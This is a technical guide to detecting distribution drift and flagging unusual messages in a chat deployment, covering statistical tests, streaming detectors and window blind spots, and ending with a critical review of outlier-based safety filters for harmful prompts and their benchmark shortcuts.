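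Clustering can hide a new topic because every message has to go into some cluster. The first questions the shop gets about running a heater from a home battery would probably land in the cluster for product questions. If ordinary product questions became less common in the same week, the cluster's share of traffic might not change. Using more clusters makes this less likely but leaves fewer messages in each one.

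### Does the shape of the data help?

Some researchers have proposed measuring the shape of a set of embeddings with persistent homology. This method draws a ball around each point and grows all the balls together. As the balls touch, separate groups of points merge, and loops may form and later fill in. A persistence diagram records the ball size at which each group or loop appears and disappears. The detector compares the diagram for new messages with the one for the reference, for example using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much movement it takes to turn one diagram into the other.

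Yang's *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (2026) compared 8 topological features with 6 classical baselines, using 2 datasets, 2 embedding models and 5 random seeds. Yang created three kinds of drift that keep the centroid, the average of all the embeddings, fixed or nearly fixed, to reduce the advantage of conventional detectors:

| Kind of drift | Centroid | Result |
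|---|---|---|
| Changing the mix of subtopics | roughly fixed | classical methods won |
| Changing the style of the text | controlled | all methods had only moderate power |
| Reorganising the geometry of the embeddings | exactly fixed | best topological feature 0.858, MMD 0.782 (AUROC) |

The best topological feature was the Wasserstein distance between diagrams of merging groups. It beat MMD at detecting geometric reorganisation by a statistically significant margin, and the topological methods took only 37–45 milliseconds per window. But classical methods were better at detecting changes in the mix of subtopics, such as a rise in injury questions at the shop. It's also unclear how often the geometry of real traffic changes while its average stays the same.

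On Kaleche's windows with unchanged mean and covariance, one common topological summary had an AUROC of 0.75 but detected none of the changes when the threshold was set to allow 1% false alarms. A better summary of the same diagrams detected 75% of them. MMD with a well-chosen bandwidth detected all of them, and so did kurtosis, a measure of how much of the data's spread comes from extreme points. Kurtosis took 0.04 milliseconds per window, while the topological methods took 4.64. A badly chosen bandwidth might also explain part of MMD's lower score in Yang's study.

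For the shop, the evidence favours starting with a classical test. A topological feature might be worth adding if the operator has seen a real change that the classical tests missed.

### Why small shifts hide

Most of these experiments changed a large share of the data. In a chat deployment, a new kind of request may start as one message in a hundred or a thousand. Call its share p, and suppose the rest of the traffic stays the same. The new distribution is then

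Q = (1 − p) × P + p × R,

where P is the old distribution and R is the distribution of the new requests. MMD is the distance between the averages of two distributions, after the kernel has mapped each message into a larger space. The average of Q lies a fraction p of the way from the average of P to the average of R, so

MMD(P, Q) = p × MMD(P, R).

If new requests make up a share p of the traffic, MMD is p times what it would be if they made up all of it, so at 1% it is a hundredth as large. Gretton and colleagues prove that the smallest MMD their test can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of messages. The n needed to detect the shift therefore grows as 1/p², so halving the share of new requests quadruples the number of messages needed.

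The same rule applies to simpler detectors. Suppose the shop has an outlier flag, a rule that marks a message as unusual if its outlier score is high enough, and that the flag fires on 1% of normal messages and 50% of the new kind. The expected share of flagged messages is

0.01 × (1 − p) + 0.50 × p = 0.01 + 0.49p.

At p = 1%, the share of flagged messages rises from 1% to 1.49%. The shop knows the normal rate from a large reference set, looks at the traffic once, and wants a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The number of messages it needs is approximately

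n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.01 × 0.99 / (0.49p)².

In the formula, 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for 5% false alarms and 80% power. For p = 1%, n is about 2,500. In that many messages, the shop would expect about 25 flags from normal traffic, give or take 5, and about 12 more from the shift. (Flag counts vary slightly more once the shift is present, and allowing for this raises n to about 2,900.) For p = 0.1%, n is about 255,000. At 2,000 messages a day, the shop could detect the larger shift in a day or two, but would need more than four months to detect the smaller one, by which time customers would have sent about 255 messages of the new kind.

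The shop needs far fewer messages if the flag fires less often on normal ones. If it fired on 0.1% of normal messages instead of 1%, and still on half of the new ones, the shop could detect a 0.1% shift with about 25,000 messages. The section on flagging single messages covers how to build such flags.

A classifier test that uses only overall accuracy does worse than the flag. Even a classifier that recognises every message of the new kind can't distinguish the other messages in the new batch from old ones, so its accuracy is at most 50% + p/2. At p = 1% that is 50.5%, and by Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula the shop would need about 62,000 held-out messages for 80% power. It would do better to count the messages in each set that the classifier confidently labels as new, which amounts to using the classifier as a kind of outlier flag.

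Experiments on images show the same pattern. Rabanser and colleagues altered 10%, 50% or all of the new images, in ways that ranged from faint noise to large rotations, and ran KS tests on their classifier's output probabilities. The tests detected the following percentages of shifts:

| Share of images altered | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
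| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Outlier detection may suit the 10% case better. When the change involves a very rare kind of request, reading a few dozen flagged messages may reveal it long before any test on the whole batch becomes significant.

### Testing each segment separately

New kinds of request often come from one part of the traffic, such as buyers of a new product. Suppose one new kind makes up 0.1% of all messages and comes entirely from a segment with a tenth of the traffic. It then makes up 1% of that segment's messages, so a test on the segment needs only about 2,500 of them. The shop would collect these from about 25,000 messages overall, which takes 13 days instead of the four months needed to test all traffic together.

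But the shop doesn't know in advance which segment will change, so it has to test all ten. At a 5% level for each test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With the Bonferroni correction, each test uses a 0.5% level, and the affected segment needs about 4,800 messages instead of about 2,500. Collecting them takes 24 days, still far less than four months.

Segmenting makes detection harder if the new requests are spread evenly across segments. They then make up the same 0.1% of each segment as of the whole, and each segment would need about 480,000 messages of its own at the stricter significance level. The overall test is therefore worth keeping as an eleventh test, which makes the correction only slightly stricter.

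The operator should choose the segments before looking at the new data, because searching for the most unusual segment amounts to running many more tests. Product, language and the page where the customer opened the chat are reasonable choices. Separating new customers from existing ones may also help, because Hicke and Tomlinson found that newcomers caused most of the drift in Bing Copilot. These calculations assume the tests are run only once, so running them every day requires further corrections.

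### Large samples and harmless differences

The large samples needed to detect small shifts also make a test sensitive to differences that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although the two sets are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right, while those in the test images are more open and centred. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold, but their check for harmful shifts classed the difference as harmless. A shop that compares 255,000 messages with its reference data will probably find many differences of this kind, such as a change in how customers write dates. The p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, so the operator also needs to look at how large the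 difference is and which messages cause it. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) combines MMD on text embeddings with a step that picks out the messages most likely to be causing the drift.

A batch can also differ from the reference only because some ordinary requests are missing. If nearly all of Sunday's messages are about deliveries, a standard two-sample test will raise an alarm, although the bot has handled thousands of them before. *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances* (Viehmann, 2021) proposes comparing the batch with whichever part of the reference matches it best. Sunday's delivery questions would match those in the reference, so the test would be less likely to raise an alarm. But it could also miss a tripling of headache questions if the reference contained enough of them to match. The test therefore suits an operator who cares mainly about new kinds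 of request.

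## Running the test continuously

A daily two-sample test at the 5% level would give the shop a false alarm about every 20 days, even if its traffic never changed. A stricter level would make false alarms rarer, but each day's test would still leave out data from earlier days. Five slightly unusual days in a row are better evidence of a change than any one of them, and streaming detectors can use that evidence.

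Most streaming detectors take in one number at a time. It could be the share of each hour's messages that an outlier flag marks as unusual, the day's MMD from the reference data, or a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one. Six detectors are especially common:

| Detector | Input | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | any number with a known normal mean and spread | allowance, threshold |
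| Page–Hinkley | any number | allowance, threshold |
| EWMA | any number | weight of the newest value, control limit |
| DDM | right and wrong answers | multipliers for a warning and an alarm |
| ADWIN | any number within a known range | confidence level |
| KSWIN | any number | window length, sample size, significance level |

Only DDM has a rule that requires labelled errors. The other methods work just as well on outlier flags, which a chat operator can compute without knowing the right answers. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) lists EWMA, ADWIN and KSWIN among the methods that need labels because research papers usually run them on a classifier's errors.

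### CUSUM and Page–Hinkley

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", dates from 1954. The operator first standardises each value by subtracting the normal mean and dividing by the normal standard deviation. If z is the standardised value, the detector updates a running sum,

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k),

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k keeps ordinary ups and downs from accumulating. The zero keeps a long quiet spell from pushing the sum so low that it hides a later rise. A smaller allowance detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms, as Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods*, point out.

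The shop gets only about 83 messages an hour, so if its outlier flag fires on 1% of normal messages, most hours will have one flag or none. A daily count works better. On a normal day the shop expects 20 flags, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Here are eight days with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5:

| Day | Standardised value | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5, raised to 0 | 0 |
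| 2 | −0.4 | 0 − 0.4 − 0.5, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.7 + 0.9 − 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.1 + 1.8 − 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 3.4 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 4.3 + 1.7 − 0.5 | 5.5, alarm |

The highest value, 1.8, corresponds to about 28 flags. A rule that required a single day three standard deviations above normal would not have raised an alarm. If daily values are independent and normally distributed, these settings give a false alarm about every 940 days and take about ten days to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation. The flag described earlier fires on half of the new messages, so a new kind of request would cause such a rise if it made up 0.45% of traffic.

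This sum detects only increases. To detect decreases as well, the operator can keep a second sum, as in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

Page–Hinkley is a variant for operators who don't know the normal mean in advance. It uses x̄, the mean of all observations so far, and computes

m_T = Σ (x_t − x̄ − δ),

where δ is the allowance. It raises an alarm when m_T is more than λ above its lowest value to date. The drawback is that x̄ gradually absorbs any change. If 100 normal days are followed by 100 days at a higher level, x̄ ends up halfway between the two levels.

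### EWMA and DDM

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent observations more weight:

Z_t = (1 − λ) × Z_(t−1) + λ × x_t.

The detector raises an alarm when Z_t is more than L standard deviations of Z above the normal mean. Z varies less than single observations do, and after the first few steps its standard deviation is √(λ/(2 − λ)) times theirs. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) recommends λ = 0.2, which gives the newest value a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. Over the shop's eight days, Z climbs to 1.08. With L = 3 the limit is about 0.99, so EWMA also raises its alarm on the eighth day.

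Ross and colleagues built their version to monitor a classifier's errors. It estimates the normal error rate from the stream and looks up the value of L that gives a chosen average run length. They published values for run lengths of 100, 400 and 1,000 observations. If the shop applied it to every message's outlier flag, even the longest run length would mean two false alarms a day, so the shop would have to work out stricter limits by simulation.

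The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate p_t over all answers graded so far and its standard error, s_t = √(p_t(1 − p_t)/t). It stores p_min and s_min from the moment when p_t + s_t was lowest. It gives a warning when p_t + s_t reaches p_min + 2s_min, and an alarm at p_min + 3s_min.

Suppose staff have graded 400 of the bot's answers and found 5% wrong, and then the error rate jumps to 15%. DDM will raise an alarm after roughly 110 more graded answers. If they had graded 4,000 answers before the jump, it would need roughly 300 more, because it averages the new answers with all the old ones. At ten graded answers a day, the alarm would take about 11 days in the first case and a month in the second.

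### ADWIN and KSWIN

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", keeps a window of recent observations and tries different ways to split it into an older and a newer part. It raises an alarm if the means of the two parts differ by at least

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the confidence level. After an alarm, ADWIN discards old observations until no split shows a significant difference. The window grows while traffic is stable and shrinks after a change, so the operator doesn't have to choose its length.

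The formula makes no assumption about how much the observations vary, so it needs a large change in the rate of a rare event to detect a shift. With 1,000 messages in each part and δ = 0.002, the share of flagged messages would have to change by 12 percentage points. Software versions of ADWIN usually use the observed variance, which makes them much more sensitive to changes in rare flags.

*Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (Raab, Heusinger and Schleif, 2020) describes KSWIN, which applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a sliding window. KSWIN compares the newest r observations with r others drawn at random from the older part of the window. It raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds √(−ln α / r), where α is the significance level. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) notes that KSWIN can run on input variables before anyone knows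 the true outcomes.

Raab and colleagues use r = 30 because larger samples made the test too sensitive for their purposes. With α = 0.0001, the gap has to exceed 0.55. A new kind of request that makes up a share p of traffic can widen the true gap by at most p, so KSWIN with these settings, run on the outlier scores of single messages, would rarely detect a new kind of request until it made up about half the traffic. Detecting one that makes up 10% would require an r of at least 920. Raab and colleagues also assume that a change in the right answers always comes with a change in the inputs, which isn't true of the shop's new refund period.

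### How the detectors compare on benchmarks

In *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, Aguiar and Cano (2023) tested nine detectors on 2,760 artificial streams, using the errors of a simple classifier as input. ADWIN and Page–Hinkley did best overall, but even ADWIN detected only 34.5% of the drifts, and only 7.4% of its alarms were correct. Local drifts affect only part of the data, as when a new kind of request appears in a chat, and they were harder to detect. Among drifts that affected one class, ADWIN detected 39% of the global ones and 22% of the local ones.

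In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) used more realistic data, drawn from seven real datasets on subjects such as electricity prices, weather and gas sensors. They shuffled each dataset to remove any drift it already contained, then introduced a change at a random point. They repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. An alarm counted as correct only if it came soon enough after the change. They chose each detector's settings using the other six datasets, so that no detector was tuned on the dataset it was tested on.

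The table compares the two studies. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of drifts detected, and a perfect score is 1. The 2026 column gives the range over four types of sudden drift.

| Detector | False alarms per stream without drift, 2023 | F1, 2023 | F1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | not tested | not tested | 0.01–0.22 |
| Page–Hinkley | 12 | 0.10 | 0.00–0.09 |
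| EWMA (Ross version) | 905 | below 0.01 | 0.00–0.09 |
| DDM | 3 | 0.03 | 0.02–0.19 |
| ADWIN | 4 | 0.12 | 0.16–0.31 |
| KSWIN | 10 | 0.06 | not tested |
| STEPD | 4,628 | below 0.01 | 0.26–0.53 |

STEPD, which compares a classifier's recent accuracy with its earlier accuracy, went from one of the worst detectors to one of the best. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute its success largely to tuning. Page–Hinkley fell in the rankings, and tuning didn't help it. SEED, a relative of ADWIN that works on blocks of data, performed best in 2026, with F1 scores between 0.24 and 0.61. Most detectors did worse on gradual drift, where only 9% to 33% of SEED's alarms were correct, depending on the type of drift.

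These streams are tables of numbers, not chat logs, and nearly all the detectors had immediate feedback on whether each prediction was right. One exception in the 2026 study, a version of the ABCD detector, used only the inputs, as a chat operator would have to. It scored 0.98 when the researchers rearranged the input features, but only 0.02 when they removed every input above the median of one feature. It could therefore miss a large change in the inputs, depending on the kind of change.

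The two rankings disagree so much that neither is a good basis for choosing a detector for chat. The shop would learn more by replaying its own logs with added injury questions. CUSUM is a sensible place to start, because the shop can check its arithmetic by hand and see which days led to an alarm.

### Slow change and the choice of reference

A rolling reference can cause a streaming detector to miss gradual drift, just as it can with a monthly comparison. Suppose the daily count of flags rises by a tenth of a standard deviation every day. If CUSUM uses a fixed mean from before the rise, the sum passes 5 on about day 15. If the shop recalculates the mean from the previous seven days, each new value is on average only 0.4 standard deviations above it. Because that is less than the allowance of 0.5, the sum does not tend to grow, even after 100 days, when the count is ten standard deviations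 above its original level.

A rolling reference also gives the detector limited time to catch a sudden change. Song (2026) explains in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* that once the reference and the current window both contain only data from after the change, the detector has no difference left to find. If it keeps no earlier evidence, it may then never detect the change.

A fixed reference has the opposite problem. If the shop starts selling a new heater and the count settles one standard deviation higher, CUSUM will raise an alarm about every ten days for as long as the shop sells it, assuming staff reset the sum to zero after each alarm.

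The shop can address the weakness of a rolling reference by running a second detector with a fixed reference. This roughly doubles the number of false alarms unless the shop makes both thresholds stricter, which delays detection. If the shop uses a fixed reference, it can update it, but only after someone has read the new messages and checked that the bot answers them well. The review takes staff time, and a reviewer's mistake would put badly answered questions into the reference.

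### Cycles and bursts

Most of these detectors assume independent observations, but even daily totals of chat traffic depend on one another. Topics vary with the day of the week, as they did in Copilot, and a cold spell can raise the number of heating questions for several days in a row.

Song measured how much such dependence can increase false alarms. In simulated sequences of 120 numbers with no change in them, each number had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. A permutation test that searched for a change, with an intended false-alarm rate of 5%, raised a false alarm on 48.8% of the sequences. Shuffling whole blocks of consecutive numbers preserves more of the dependence, and blocks of 20 reduced the rate to 4.5%. But the test then detected only 22% of real changes, whereas with blocks of five it detected 70% and had a false-alarm rate of 10.4%.

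The simplest way to handle weekly cycles is to use windows of exactly one week. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) looked for leaks in a water network by comparing pressure readings from consecutive windows. One-day windows picked up the weekends, while one-week windows picked up mainly the leak. Longer windows delay detection, because a problem that starts on Monday makes up only a seventh of a one-week window by Tuesday. Alternatively, the shop can compare each Saturday with earlier Saturdays. This avoids the delay, but a month of reference data contains only four or five Saturdays, too few to estimate a normal mean and spread precisely. Handling yearly cycles, such as the start of the heating season, would require several years of logs.

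A single user can also distort the count. If one worried customer sends 15 messages that the flag marks as unusual, the day's count rises by 3.4 standard deviations and CUSUM's sum by 2.9. Two such customers on consecutive days would set off an alarm. The shop can prevent this by counting each customer at most once a day, but this requires a way to recognise customers, which a website chat without a login may not have. It also discards information when one person's repeated messages are the first sign of a real problem. A later section covers the separate task of running a detector inside a single conversation.

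### The window dilemma

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. In a changing stream, every observation may come from a slightly different distribution, and one observation is not enough to estimate a distribution. A detector therefore has to pool observations into windows, and the drift it finds depends on where the windows begin and end.

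They illustrate this with a stream whose mean rises in steps from about 0 to 10. If a detector splits the stream in the middle, the two halves have means of roughly 2.5 and 7.5, so the change looks half as large as it was. If it moves the split close to the end, the newer window gives a good estimate of the final mean, but the older one averages about 5. No split gives both the starting and the final values. Choosing where to split would require knowing how the stream had changed, which is what the detector is supposed to determine.

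Second, they argue that there is usually no way to check whether an alarm was right, because real streams have no record of when they drifted. Researchers often retrain a model after each alarm and treat any improvement as evidence that the alarm was right. But retraining on newer data often helps anyway, so a detector that raises many alarms can look good even if its alarms are wrong. Finally, they argue that a yes-or-no alarm gives very little information about what has changed or whether the change matters.

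Gower-Winter and colleagues tested how useful drift detectors are on 11 real or partly real data streams. They attached four detectors, including DDM and ADWIN, to two simple classifiers and reset the classifier after each alarm. They compared these with more advanced classifiers and with ordinary random forests, which combine many decision trees. They used no drift detector with the forests and retrained them on a schedule, either on the latest batch or on all the data so far.

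Detectors helped the simple classifiers. Naive Bayes, for example, had a median rank of 17 on its own and 9 with the best detector. But the forest that retrained on all the data had a median rank of 3. The best rank, 2, went to a more advanced forest that does use drift detectors. However, that forest could learn from each observation as it arrived, while the ordinary forests were updated only on a schedule. When the researchers put the advanced forest on the same schedule, one of the two ordinary forests was more accurate on all 11 streams.

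This result doesn't carry over directly to the shop, which rents its model and has few graded answers to retrain it with. The shop wants an alarm so that its staff know when to read messages. For that purpose, "Do this week's messages differ from February's?" is a well-defined question, even if the answer doesn't show when the change began. Staff can partly check an alarm by reading the messages behind it, but they can't check for missed drifts this way because a missed drift raises no alarm.

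The experiment suggests that the shop should compare the streaming detector with having staff read messages on a schedule. Suppose a new kind of request makes up 0.1% of traffic, or about 14 messages a week. If staff read 50 random messages each week, they have about a 5% chance of seeing one in any given week. If they read 50 of the roughly 147 messages that the outlier flag marks, the chance is over 90%. CUSUM on the daily count would take about 170 days on average to raise an alarm, because the new requests add only one flag a day. For rare requests, then, reading flagged messages weekly would work much better than waiting for the alarm. The streaming detector is more useful for larger shifts between readings, or for a company with too many flagged messages to read.

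The objection to yes-or-no alarms applies fully to chat. An operator who learns only that "drift" has occurred still has to find out which messages changed. Gower-Winter and colleagues want researchers to study where and how data change, as well as when, rather than abandon drift detection.

### Drifts that a window scheme cannot see

Even unlimited data would not let the common window schemes detect every drift. Hinder and colleagues prove this for detectors that compare pairs of windows. They imagine so much data that chance plays no part, and a distance measure that is zero only when two distributions are identical. Write f(t) for the share of traffic at time t that belongs to some kind of message. The detector misses a drift if and only if, for every kind of message and every pair of windows it compares,

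average of f over the first window = average of f over the second window.

If f can satisfy this condition without being constant, some real drifts are invisible to the detector. The three usual schemes all allow this:

| Reference | Drifts the detector cannot see |
|---|---|
| a sliding window just before the current one, of the same length | any pattern that repeats once per window length |
| a fixed initial period | any such pattern after the initial period, if its average matches that period's |
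| all data so far | changes within the initial period, if the shares then stay constant at that period's average |

A detector that compares each week with the week before will miss a shift that repeats every week. Suppose customers fit their heaters on Saturdays, so questions about wiring make up 14% of messages that day and none on other days, with equal traffic every day. Any seven consecutive days contain one Saturday's worth of messages, so wiring questions always make up 2% of the window and the detector finds no difference. If the bot is bad at wiring questions, it will give bad answers every Saturday without causing an alarm.

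The pattern stays hidden only if it is present from the start. If customers only began asking about wiring in March, the share of wiring questions would rise from 0% to 2%, and a detector with February as its fixed reference could detect the change with enough data.

In simulations with windows of 100 observations, a test based on MMD missed the drifts that the theorem predicted it would miss and caught the others, with one exception among 25 combinations of stream and window scheme. Small changes can remove these blind spots. In the water network, shortening the window from seven days to six and a half made the weekly pattern detectable again, and a bank holiday could have a similar effect on the shop's traffic. KSWIN has a related weakness, which Raab and colleagues acknowledge. If the stream switches back and forth at certain rates, the newest observations and the randomly chosen older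 ones may keep coming from the same phase.

Using several window lengths leaves fewer drifts undetected, because a drift must then be invisible at every length to be missed. One-day windows would let the shop detect the Saturday wiring questions, though not a pattern that repeats identically every day. But they would also raise alarms every ordinary weekend, which the shop chose weekly windows to avoid. Hinder and colleagues suggest choosing windows so that the drifts they miss are exactly the ones the operator expects and doesn't want to hear about. For the shop, this would mean keeping the weekly windows and checking separately, at least once, that the bot can handle what customers ask on Saturdays.

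## Flagging a single message that lies outside the reference

The shop can compute the outlier score behind its flag from distances between embeddings, from the probabilities a language model gives to the words, or with a small model fitted to the reference data.

### Distance from the reference data

The simplest score is the distance from a message's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference data. The choice of k determines whether a rare request counts as an outlier. Suppose two customers in the reference data asked which heater suits an orchid greenhouse. With k = 1, a third such question gets a low score because its nearest neighbour is almost identical. With k = 10, it gets a high score because only two of the reference messages are about orchids, so its tenth-nearest neighbour is about something else and lies farther away.

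The Mahalanobis distance instead summarises the reference data by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. The distance of an embedding z is

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

A given step counts for more in a direction where reference messages hardly vary. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, uncorrelated, each with a mean of 0, and with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. The formula then becomes √((z₁/3)² + (z₂/0.5)²), which gives these distances:

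| Message | Embedding | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Message B is closer to the mean than A, but it gets the higher score because reference messages rarely differ in that direction.

Message C shows a weakness of the method. Suppose the first number varies so much because half of the reference messages, about orders, lie near −3 and the other half, about refunds, lie near 3. Message C then gets the lowest possible score, although the nearest reference message is about 3 away. A nearest-neighbour score would correctly rank it far above A. Another remedy is to use several means. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a paper on a safety filter for language models, measures a prompt's distance to the mean of the safe training prompts and to the mean of the unsafe ones, and flags the prompt if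 the smaller distance exceeds a threshold.

The Mahalanobis distance also needs a lot of reference data. With 768 dimensions, Σ has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate, and it has no inverse if there are fewer than 769 reference messages. Adding a small constant to its diagonal makes Σ invertible but doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

### Perplexity

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text with T tokens is

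exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)).

If the three tokens in a message have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the message's perplexity is 4.6. If the last probability is 0.001 instead, the perplexity rises to 21.5.

Perplexity measures how predictable a message's wording is to a particular language model. A general model may assign low perplexity to a fluent question about headaches and high perplexity to a misspelt question about delivery, which is the opposite of what the shop wants. Fine-tuning the model on the shop's logs would make the score depend more on what is normal for the shop.

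### AP-OOD: a learned alternative to averaging

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how averaging token vectors can hide an outlier. Each normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each outlier has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text averages to about (0, 0), so no score based on the average can tell the outliers from the normal texts.

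AP-OOD uses weighted averages instead. It learns several direction vectors w, and for each one it gives a token z a weight proportional to exp(β × w·z), where β controls how much the weights differ. It calculates the weighted average of the message's tokens and does the same for all the reference tokens together. The score is based on the squared differences between the two averages along each direction:

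d² = Σ (w · average for the message − w · average for the reference)².

Suppose the only direction is w = (1, 1) and β = 1. A normal text has two tokens, with values of 2 and −2 along w and weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so their weighted average is 1.93. Both tokens of an outlier have a value of 0, so their average is 0. The reference average is also about 1.93, so d² is about 0 for normal texts and 3.7 for outliers. If β = 0, all tokens have equal weight, and if there are also as many directions as dimensions, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

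Training finds directions that give reference texts low scores, and an extra term keeps the directions from shrinking to zero. Examples of outliers are optional.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on audio recordings as well as text. In the first of their two main text tasks, a model had learned to summarise BBC news, and the outliers were articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. In the second, a model had learned to translate English into French, and the outliers included legal, medical and religious texts. The table shows the average share of outliers that each score missed when 95% of normal texts passed:

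| Score | Summarising | Translating |
|---|---|---|
| AP-OOD | 5% | 75% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40% | 80% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61% | 80% |
| Perplexity of the model's output | 63% | 77% |

The first three scores used the model's representation of the input. AP-OOD did somewhat better on translation when it used the output, but still missed 70% of outliers. Learned pooling helped greatly with one set of outliers and only slightly with the other. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity did relatively badly on summaries because a text has many valid summaries, which makes the model uncertain even about normal inputs.

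They haven't tested the method on large chat models. One obstacle they mention is that these models' training data are often secret and so broad that it is hard to find texts outside them. A team that uses its own logs as the reference avoids this problem.

### Trust The Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use outlier scores as a safety filter. Their system, T3, learns what safe prompts look like from about 40,000 examples and treats unusual prompts as potentially harmful. It needs no harmful examples. It works in four steps:

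1. Embed every prompt with three models: Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2.
2. Draw a ball around each reference prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference data. Draw a ball around each test prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts.
3. For each embedding model, calculate the four features in the table below.
4. Fit a model to the resulting 12 numbers for safe prompts, and score each test prompt by how unusual its 12 numbers are.

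| Feature | Value for a test prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if it lies inside any reference prompt's ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | the number of reference balls it lies inside, divided by k times the number of reference prompts |
| Recall | the share of reference prompts that lie inside its own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if any reference prompt lies inside its own ball, otherwise 0 |

For the last step, Ganguly and colleagues tried a Gaussian mixture, which estimates a probability density, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe data.

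T3's best-known result comes from OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts. The T3 paper reports that the method wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts when it caught 95% of offensive posts. The paper compares this with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a safety classifier it presents as the best existing method, but three other systems in the same table had lower rates than DuoGuard, including PolyGuard, at 53%, and Perspective, a commercial toxicity scorer, at 52%.

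The 2.0% also seems to measure a different kind of error. Another of the paper's tests used 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, and had a reported error of 4.35%. That matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts, but it would be 10.9 of the 250 safe ones. The percentages are therefore probably the share of harmful texts that T3 missed when it let 95% of safe prompts through. If so, T3 missed only 2% of the offensive posts, but it also flagged 5% of safe prompts. At the shop, that would mean about 100 false alarms a day, probably far more than the messages that deserved attention.

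T3's score for a prompt also depends on which other prompts are in the test batch. An offensive post in a batch with many similar posts has close neighbours, so its ball is small and probably contains no safe prompts. If it contains none, the post's recall and coverage are zero, which makes it look unusual. At the shop, an odd message would often arrive among ordinary ones. If the ordinary messages come from the same distribution as the reference data, the odd message's ball contains as many reference messages, on average, as an ordinary message's ball, so recall and coverage don't help identify it.

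Ganguly and colleagues measured how much T3 relies on these two features. With all four features, T3's error was below 2% in each of four comparisons. With only precision and density, it was between 20% and 35%, which is a better guide to how T3 would handle isolated odd messages. The error also depends on the embedding model. With larger embedding models, T3's error on OffensEval was between 28% and 41%.

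### Detecting harm or detecting the dataset

The safe prompts came from collections of instructions for AI assistants, such as Alpaca and Dolly, while the offensive texts came from social media. A detector that could only distinguish instructions from social media posts would also have done well on this test. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, found that prompt datasets were easy to tell apart in every representation it tested.

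T3's multilingual results have the same problem. T3 detected harmful prompts about equally well in 14 languages, using a safe reference set that Ganguly and colleagues describe as English. But the safe prompts in the comparison came from the same collection as the reference set, so a detector that flagged every Polish message would also have scored very well on harmful Polish prompts.

A fairer test takes safe and harmful texts from the same source, as OR-Bench does with harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. On it, T3 had an error of 22% to 25% and an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, so it can detect more than a difference between datasets. The safety classifier Llama Guard had a lower error of 15%. On a dataset of paired answers, one preferred by human raters and one rejected, T3 did no better than chance. This test was especially hard because the two answers often differed by only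 a few words and some of the preferred ones contained profanity.

The OR-Bench experiment doesn't show how many harmless but unusual prompts T3 would flag if its reference contained only everyday requests, as a shop's would. Ganguly and colleagues used 3,500 of the benchmark's harmless prompts as the reference data for this experiment, so such prompts were normal by definition.

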